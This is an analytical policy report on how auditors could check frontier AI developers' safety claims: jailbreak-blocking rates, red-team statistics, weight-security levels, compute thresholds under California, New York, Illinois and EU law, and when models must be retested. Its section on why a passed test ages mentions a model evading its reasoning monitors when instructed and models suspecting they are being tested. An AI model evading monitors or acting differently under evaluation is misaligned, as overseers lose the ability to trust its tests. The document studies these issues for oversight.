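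The relative standard is the easiest to test, provided Anthropic has kept a working copy of its first classifiers. But if a filter lets through the same share of requests as before and the model behind it has become far more capable, each failure does more damage. In its policy, Anthropic promises that models that could help create novel weapons will have protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. For the same models, it recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, which would stop even well-funded teams, so Anthropic could keep its promise and still fall short of its recommendation.

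OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards meet its absolute standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses them and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its first "Critical" model, met the standard.

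In the framework, OpenAI also promises to identify a way to measure how well each safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. An auditor could ask for these thresholds and check that OpenAI wrote them before running the tests. They should be in the full internal report on Astra's safeguards. OpenAI published only a summary of that report, because some details could help attackers.

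### What developers can measure

Developers often test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a product to find its weaknesses. One measure is the effort an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works unchanged on many forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and that the aim is to make them hard to find. Effort is therefore a good measure, but it means little unless the developer also reports how skilled the attackers were and what they could see. OpenAI's own red team could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' rules, so it should find more per hour than outsiders would.

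Another measure is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block. Developers have to report it together with the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refuse, because a filter that refuses every request would also block every harmful one.

How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks also matters. If a working jailbreak appears every 20 days and the developer takes two days to notice and fix it, the model is open to attack a tenth of the time. How bad that is depends on the threat. OpenAI thinks someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help over many steps, so a two-day opening might not be enough. It could be enough for a cyberattack, since Astra built a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours in one of OpenAI's tests. A developer therefore needs a separate time limit for fixing jailbreaks for each kind of threat.

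An auditor also has to check which event a response time is measured from. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring for models that misbehave during training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could use logs to check whether staff met these targets. But the time is counted from when the monitor flags something, so a failure to detect suspicious activity would not count as a missed target.

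Finally, a blocking rate covers only the traffic that passes through the safeguards. OpenAI monitors customers' use of Astra for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions, but has disclosed two limits. It does not monitor use through its Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

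### How GPT-6 Astra's safeguards did

OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other AI models had written to get past the refusals of OpenAI's models. To check whether Astra could resist more than the attacks it had seen in training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model whose prompts it had not used in training. The test covered the model without the filters used in the public product.

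SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. It used its own requests, some of which the model should refuse and some of which it should answer. OpenAI published both sets of results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: jailbreaks on severe biological risks refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| OpenAI: jailbreaks on cyber attack refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
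| SecureBio: harmful biology requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

If a criterion required safeguards to stop 95% of dangerous biology requests, Astra would pass on OpenAI's prompts and fail on SecureBio's, even though not all of SecureBio's requests used jailbreaks. One likely reason is that the two organisations define "harmful" differently. SecureBio has noted that the answers it counts as failures to refuse vary widely in risk. A criterion that sets a percentage therefore needs a shared definition of what the safeguards should block, with examples of requests that should and should not be blocked.

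Astra also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, nearly five times as many as its predecessor. That matters because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If one biology request in a thousand were harmful and the rest resembled SecureBio's harmless ones, about 98% of the requests Astra refused would be harmless. If a criterion covered only blocking, a developer could score better by refusing more harmless requests.

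Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. In cybersecurity, a jailbreak counted only if it made the model break OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI rated its severity partly by how much hacking ability the model kept. Some attempts may therefore have partly succeeded. OpenAI's description omits how many hours the organisations spent and how many attempts they made, and an auditor would need both.

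### What zero failures can show

Testers who find no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If all n attempts to defeat a safeguard fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/n of such attempts would succeed. That limit is 1% after 300 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. The 3 approximates −ln 0.05.

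This rule fits one of OpenAI's results quite well. To find out how GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, would behave at work, OpenAI had it redo 50,319 coding tasks from the company's own staff and flagged misbehaviour by severity. It found 42 cases at severity 3 and none at severity 4. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/50,319 on the rate of severity-4 cases, or about one task in 17,000. If staff gave the model a million similar tasks, up to about 60 severity-4 cases would still be consistent with the test.

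Even this figure holds only if the test resembles real use and the flagging system catches what it should. In nearly 5% of the tasks, the model's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Zero failures in a few attempts show very little. Four red-teaming organisations tested Astra, and none found a serious jailbreak. If each organisation counts as one attempt, the exact 95% upper limit is 53%, so the result is consistent with about half of all similar organisations being able to find one. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few attempts. Each organisation's many separate attempts add information, but attempts by the same people using the same ideas are not independent.

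A limit on the chance that a single attempt succeeds can also sound stricter than it is. To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, testers would need to make about 5,800 attempts without getting past the safeguards, or 58 for each attempt the attacker makes.

### Why attackers break the rule

The calculation assumes that attackers do not learn from earlier attempts. A four-digit lock, for example, has 10,000 combinations. If a tester tries 300 at random, there is a 97% chance that none works. When none does, the rule correctly gives a random guess less than a 1% chance of opening the lock. But the 300 failures don't show whether the lock clicks whenever one digit is right. If it does, someone who listens can work out the digits one at a time and open it in at most 40 tries.

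People who attack AI safeguards learn from the responses they get, and they can share a successful method so that others succeed on their first attempt. The failure rate that testers measured may therefore be accurate for their own attacks but far too low for later ones.

OpenAI has a test that addresses part of this problem. Its attackers hold long conversations with the model and change their approach based on its answers. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI reports the success rate as n grows. Astra did better than earlier models. This test is closer to a real attack than a fixed list of prompts is, and a criterion could require a certain success rate for a stated n. But it only measures resistance to the attackers OpenAI was able to build.

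### Why a passed test ages

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much attacks can improve. It refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's newest jailbreak prompts for high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI points out that attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models, so the 5.8% figure does not describe ordinary use, and that filters add protection in the public product. Astra's figure reflects attacks that existed before its release, and it may also fall once someone builds attackers specifically to defeat Astra.

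OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in Astra suggests that an auditor who tests only known attacks and variations on them could miss failures. OpenAI first retried old cyber jailbreaks, and none led to a successful attack on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Systematic variations on known attacks also failed. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, and it added protections against them.

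Two teams searching separately for jailbreaks can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team finds ten, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If its eight are also 40% of all the jailbreaks, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy jailbreaks, and it can't be calculated if the lists don't overlap.

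A new model can also weaken a safeguard that has not changed. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which works only if the reasoning reveals them. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra also sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade its monitors. A monitor that passed its tests with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore needs to be tested again with Astra.

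### Security levels for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Several frameworks describe security with a five-level scale from RAND, the research organisation. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker it should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5.

Numbered security levels are more precise than "adequate". Google's 2025 framework used levels 2 to 4. Anthropic thinks developers of models that can help create novel weapons, or automate research, will probably need roughly level 4. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, sets level 3 as the goal for a model that can carry out damaging cyber attacks cheaply, and describes that level as stopping theft by most malicious attackers.

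An auditor can check whether a company has the controls that experts associate with a security level, and whether hired intruders get past them. The auditor cannot directly check whether the controls have prevented theft, since a company may not know that a skilled thief has taken its weights. Google declined to fix a list of controls for each level because it expected them to "evolve substantially". A company could therefore keep the same level while its controls changed, and an auditor would have to decide each year whether the current controls still met that level.

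OpenAI instead lists controls without naming a RAND level, such as multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and staff on call at all hours. Auditors already know how to check these, and OpenAI says its practices align with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. But the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can work out a security level from principles like these. An auditor could confirm that every control is in place and still not know which attackers the controls would stop.

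A developer can also change which attackers its safeguards must stop. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under pressure from a state, from the attackers its ASL-3 security must stop. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question. Because the change altered what "ASL-3" means, an audit report should name the attackers it covers.

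### Checking the process or the result

Since test results go out of date quickly, an auditor could instead check whether the developer followed its process by running the tests it promised, fixing each failure and retrying old jailbreaks on the new model. Those findings stay true even after attackers discover new attacks. Anthropic's yearly outside review works this way.

A process check can also expose serious problems. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a "Critical" model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text sets out only the lower, "High" standard. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. By its own account, it paused some training for two weeks and then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced that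 Astra was Critical. An auditor could ask for the Critical standard, check its date against the training logs, and decide whether this was a halt. OpenAI might reply that the promise does not apply to a model that only might be Critical, and the auditor could report that reply too.

A developer can follow a good procedure and still have weak safeguards. A process check can even reward poor testing. A company that fixed 28 of the 30 jailbreaks its red team reported would look worse on such a check than one whose red team found none and so left nothing to fix.

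An auditor can reduce this problem by planting a weakness in a private copy of the system, without telling the red team, and seeing whether they find it. If they miss it, their clean report on the real system is only weak evidence that its safeguards are adequate. This still checks the red team's process, but it measures whether that process works.

Testing the safeguards serves the public better than reviewing the developer's procedures, because people care whether the safeguards hold. It is also the only way to catch a developer whose procedures are sound but aimed at the wrong threat. But the findings apply only to the attacks the auditor tried, on the day of the test. The two checks work best together, because testing shows how strong the safeguards are now, and reviewing the procedures gives some reason to expect the developer to keep them that way.

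### A draft criterion

The following criterion would apply to a developer that claims its safeguards are good enough to release a model that can help novices make known biological weapons. The figures are placeholders.

- Criterion: the safeguards block at least 95% of dangerous biology requests and refuse at most 2% of harmless ones. No outside team finds a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. The developer fixes every confirmed jailbreak within two days of its first known use.
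- Evidence: a list of every route to the model, with traffic records; each team's hours, access and full set of attempts, including partial successes; and a dated record of every jailbreak, from first use to fix.
- Test: the auditor measures both rates with requests that it keeps secret, after agreeing with the developer on examples of what counts as dangerous. It chooses ten teams and checks their skill with a planted weakness. It also retries old jailbreaks on the live system. One success by any team means that the claim fails. If no team succeeds, the report gives the date and the upper limit, which for ten teams is 26%.
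- Remaining judgement: whether hired teams are as patient and inventive as real attackers, whether 100 hours is enough, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

By SecureBio's figures, Astra blocked 82.9% of harmful requests and refused 4.7% of harmless ones, so it would fail both percentage limits. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet the limit on harmless requests but blocked even fewer harmful ones. OpenAI could fairly object that it never agreed to SecureBio's definition of a dangerous request, so the auditor and the developer have to settle on the examples before anyone runs the test.

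## Which models, which deployments and when to test again

The test results for GPT-6 Astra's safeguards cover one version of one model. By December there was also GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the Zero Energy network in much less time. If an auditor had signed a report on "Astra" in September, many readers would have assumed it covered both versions.

An auditor needs a list of models before testing anything. A developer can keep a model off that list by arguing that it is too small for the law to cover, that it is only an update of a model somebody has already tested, or that the company has not really deployed it. Until the auditor and the developer agree on the list, nobody can say which models the findings apply to.

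### Limits on computing power and revenue

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), including those used in any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definitions in New York and Illinois are materially identical, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

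A developer above only the computing limit has to publish a short report on each model it releases. A developer that is also above the revenue limit has to publish a safety framework as well. In Illinois, it must also hire an auditor from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. An auditor can check revenue in the company's accounts, and because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company cannot avoid the limit by using a small subsidiary. But a start-up that has raised billions and sold nothing faces only the lighter requirements, however capable its model is. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

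The European Union sets its limit ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run starts. If it will exceed the limit, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

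Even a limit this exact can be hard to apply to a model close to it. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 75 days, each capable of at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the American limit. If they average 35%, it is 9.1 × 10²⁵, just under. An auditor would need the cluster's logs to tell which average was correct.

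### One model family under each rule

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. It uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune the model, then connects it to a web browser and lets it run code. A customer then adapts the fine-tuned model for its own business, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Version | Total operations | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
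|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 × 10²⁵ | Below the limit | Presumed systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission |
| Fine-tuned by the developer | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | A frontier model, so the developer must publish a report when it deploys it | Still the same model, with the same duties |
| Connected to tools | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | A new report only if the model is now "substantially modified" | Still the same model, with the same duties |
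| Adapted by the customer | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Unclear | The customer has no duties as a developer, unless it cannot find out the original total |

Connecting the tools probably adds more risk than some of the fine-tuning, since a model that can browse and run code can carry out an attack it could previously only describe. But connecting them requires no training, so it doesn't move the model any closer to a limit on training compute.

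The customer's version is the hardest case. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training total. Here a third is about 3.7 × 10²⁵, well above the customer's 2 × 10²⁵. But if the customer cannot find out or estimate the original total, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10²⁵ limit, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴. The customer used six times that, so it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk, with duties covering only its own changes. The same work can therefore have opposite legal results, depending on whether the original developer disclosed its training total.

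State law does not settle whether a customer that fine-tunes a model has to count the original developer's computing power as its own. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the text seems to require this. On that reading, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure. The text also supports the opposite reading, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers in New York, but it doesn't include fine-tuning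 in that list. Curl suggests counting the whole total but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, and acknowledges that this test would also be ambiguous.

### What a sharp line misses

A computing threshold helps an auditor because the developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments from a legal research institute, argues that thresholds help keep regulation narrow but warns that numerical ones are particularly likely to become obsolete.

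Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when California passed its law in September 2025 would need half as many by January 2027 and an eighth as many by September 2029. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that better hardware and more investment will push more models over the limit. A fixed limit could therefore cover many ordinary models while missing efficient ones that are more dangerous.

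*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives DeepSeek's models as an example of what the law's limit misses. They fell below it in 2025, although American government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is better evidence that the law misses models with weak safeguards than that it misses models with dangerous abilities, because a jailbreak leads to catastrophe only if the model has dangerous abilities.

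Distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) is a more serious gap. The small model can come close to the large one's abilities with far less computing power. A developer could train a model above the limit, keep it private, and sell only the small copy. As first signed, New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's definition, which does not mention distillation. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably also escape the state laws, however much computing power it used, because they cover only models with broad training data and general abilities.

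A developer could instead define the covered models by ability. METR's example framework applies to any model that, once fully trained, could match the leading models of the "top 5 to 15 AI companies". This wording won't go out of date, but an auditor would have to rank the companies, and the fifth company's best model may be much stronger than the fifteenth's.

The European rules combine the two approaches, so an auditor still has a number to start from. A model above the limit is presumed risky unless its developer proves that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer keeps all its duties until the Commission accepts the argument. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the test is what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

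Lawmakers expected the computing limits to become outdated. The Commission can change the European limit without a new law, and its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technology requires it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The law tells it to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Those preferences favour another computing limit, since nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained.

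### When an update becomes a new model

The American state laws require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but California's does not define the phrase. Instead, each large developer's framework has to describe how the company decides whether a change is substantial, so the company under audit writes the auditor's criterion. An auditor could check a commitment to publish a new report after any retraining that uses more than 1% of the original computing power. If the developer instead commits to a new report whenever its safety team considers a change substantial, the auditor can only ask the team. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they may have no written rule.

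In the EU, the original developer's updates never count as a new model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of one "lifecycle", during which the developer must keep assessing the risks. The developer therefore can't avoid its duties by arguing over whether a version is new. But a single "model" may then include several years of versions with very different abilities, so readers would learn little from an audit report that gives only the model's name. The EU's Code of Practice is also vague about which updates require a full risk assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must complete its full risk process before releasing a new model and before a "significant update" of an existing one.

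### Experimental releases and previews

California law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Making it available for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count.

Suppose a developer releases a model first to outside testers, then to thirty chosen customers, and finally to everyone. Sharing it with the testers isn't a deployment, but sharing it with the customers probably is, even if the developer calls this stage a preview, because they will use the model for their own work. If the developer says it wanted the customers' feedback, an auditor could examine the contracts and a sample of the traffic. If the customers pay and most of their requests concern their own business, evaluation is not the main purpose of this stage.

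Google and its critics disagreed over this question in 2025. On 25 March, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback before the full launch. She said that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month, then made the model generally available in June.

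In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitments and asked it to define "deployment" as the point when the public can use a model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model at issue had gone through rigorous safety checks.

The first card was two months early by Google's definition and three weeks late by its critics' definition. Both sides agreed on the dates, so an auditor could not have settled the dispute by investigating. The Seoul commitments promise public transparency but set no deadline for it. The critics' definition is better, because the number of people who can misuse a model depends on who has access to it, not on its label. Google's strongest point was that it had tested the model before release, so only the publication was late. But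 outsiders could not confirm this until they saw the card.

The newer laws would not all settle such a dispute. In the EU, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so calling the model "experimental" would make no difference. In California, a company could argue that a public trial falls under the exception because it exists mainly to evaluate the model. This would stretch the exception, since most people who use a public chatbot are trying to get something done. But the text does not specify whether the "primary purpose" is the developer's or the user's.

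### Models that never leave the company

California's law partly covers the danger from models used only inside the company. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". The company must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The public doesn't see these summaries. The law doesn't define "extensively", so one company might apply the word to a model that fifty researchers use daily, and another only to a model that the whole staff uses.

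The EU treats some internal use as a release. According to the European Commission, a company has placed a model on the market if it relies on the model internally for work that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or if that internal use affects people's rights within the EU. An unreleased model that answers customers' complaints would probably count, but one that only runs research experiments probably would not, because the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

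Anthropic's current policy is more specific about research. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, Anthropic includes every internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". An auditor could look for such models in the company's computing-cluster records, although "large-scale" still needs a numerical threshold.

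### How soon to test again

Anthropic's first framework relied on a three-month testing interval and a sixfold buffer to stop a model from becoming dangerous between tests. The buffer is measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. A test with this buffer should give a warning while a model has only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

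In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had been three days late with one round of tests and had not designed the tests in one domain around the buffer. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving smoothly. At the ninefold yearly growth that its policy gives as an example of a normal pace, three days add less than 2% but three months add 73%, so without a buffer, a model just below the threshold at one test could be well past it by the next.

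Anthropic then replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model, and extended the interval from three months to six. It explained that the short interval had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well, and that the three extra days had produced better evaluations. This is a fair reason for a longer interval, but the new wording was harder to check. It required comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after the main training run. An auditor could check the old interval with a calendar, but would now have to decide when enhancements began to accumulate.

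The right interval also depends on how fast models improve. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, which a sixfold buffer would cover. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in November, it would grow ninefold in six months, so a model could exceed the buffer between two tests. A trigger based on growth in effective compute adjusts automatically, since a fourfold increase takes less than four months at the doubled pace.

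Anthropic's current policy no longer contains the fourfold trigger. Besides its regular Risk Reports, the company promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Usefully, small gains add up across releases, because Anthropic must compare each new model with the last one it analysed. But the policy gives no figure for "significantly", and a section of a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, counts as an analysis, so a brief section could reset the comparison.

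Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after "determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those the company has already analysed. The 30 days start only when the company reaches this conclusion, so staff could have been using the model for months by then. An auditor should ask when staff first used the model and when the company reached its conclusion, and report the gap between the two dates.

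Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice combine several triggers for testing. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life, a full assessment before release, monitoring afterwards, and another assessment before the company updates its report on the model. This reduces the trade-off Anthropic described between frequent and thorough testing, because staff can run quick tests often and keep thorough ones for important decisions. An auditor could check whether a company followed this schedule if the company wrote down the testing points in advance.

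### A criterion for coverage and timing

A drafter could combine these points in a criterion for a developer that claims to have a current safety assessment for every model in use. The figures are placeholders.

- Criterion: the developer completes an assessment of each version of a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and before more than 50 employees use it or it works for more than a day without human approval. It publishes a summary no later than the first outside use, including any use in a preview or experimental release by people it did not hire to test the model. An assessment expires after six months, after a twofold increase in effective compute, or when the developer gives the model a new kind of tool, whichever comes first.
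- Evidence: a register of every version, with its training total, its tools and a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file of weights, which changes if any weight changes); records of computing use, staff access and billing; and the dated assessments.
- Test: the auditor makes a separate list of versions from the usage records and matches it to the register by fingerprint. For each version, the auditor compares the date of first use with the dates of the assessment and the summary, and checks whether any trigger came before the next assessment. The audit report lists the versions it covers and the length of every delay.
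- Remaining judgement: which tools count as a new kind, whether several nearly identical versions can share an assessment, and how to estimate effective compute.

The rule on shared assessments would need the most work, because even trivial retraining changes a model's fingerprint and a developer may produce hundreds of versions a year. The auditor could let versions share an assessment if they have the same tools and score within an agreed margin of each other on a short set of tests.

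Under this criterion, Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 22 days late, whatever Google called the release. If Google's records showed that it had finished its safety tests before 25 March, the auditor would report a late publication, not a missing assessment.

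## Who decides what the words mean

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and thereby California's SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group saw no sign of the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires for such a model. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

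### Two readings of one clause

The clause is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each row gives a threshold, the harm a model above it could do, and the safeguards the company must then have. In the row for "High" cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", or wide use of the model inside OpenAI. The harm column of that row describes a model that gets around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed to complete a serious cyberattack.

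The Midas Project read the list of safeguards on its own, so a "High" rating was enough to trigger them. OpenAI read the list together with the harm column, so the safeguards applied only if the model also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI explained this reading in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework could give the other impression and promised to clarify it in future versions.

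OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. The framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in that row involves an autonomous model. But the Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. Other items in the safeguards column have their own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could have added one about autonomy. Another table in the framework suggests a misalignment report for any model with both long-range autonomy and a "High" rating. If OpenAI is right, the disputed clause adds little to that. In April 2025, long before the dispute, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said of the clause, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

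OpenAI could have complied under either reading. Its framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company can make in a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI could have written such a report, arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, and an auditor could then have examined the argument.

That argument would have been hard to win. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a safeguards report, because the monitoring checks a model's actions only after they happen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had early access, saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the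 challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently on the two parts of its reading. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first, more cautious rule to both, the model would probably have needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading, since a model that may be able to automate a whole cyberattack may also be able to act for a long time without direction.

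California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, did not settle the question. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The only interpretation published by then had appeared on the day of the release and came from the company accused of the breach.

Illinois's law requires a verdict, so an auditor working under it could not have stopped there and would have had to choose one reading or report a separate verdict for each.

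### The candidates

Several bodies could give an answer that other people would accept. They differ in legal power, expertise, independence from the developer and speed.

| Interpreter | Legal power | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Guidance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can rewrite its own framework | Highest | None | Days | Notes in system cards, change logs |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | High | Low, since developers are its members | Probably months | A comparison of thresholds, without a shared definition |
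| California, New York and Illinois | Can seek penalties | Limited so far | High | Slow | Little on disputed wording |
| CAISI | None over state laws or company frameworks | High | Depends on developers for access | Could be fast | Tests of models, not rulings on words |
| European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Growing | High | Months | Guidelines and a Code of Practice |
| Courts | Final | Low without expert witnesses | Highest | Years | None yet on these terms |

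The people who best understand a safety framework usually work for the company that wrote it, or used to. Outside experts also move into industry and government. Of the people who wrote or advised on a Carnegie Endowment report about California's law, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third in the state's emergency services office. Such moves spread knowledge, but they make it hard to find an interpreter who is both expert and independent.

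### When the developer interprets its own words

A developer can interpret its own commitments fastest, but it also has the strongest interest in how they are read. It can be hard to tell a clarification from a change, as when version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | Earlier wording | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
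| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Which work | Developing novel weapons | The whole path, from design to release |

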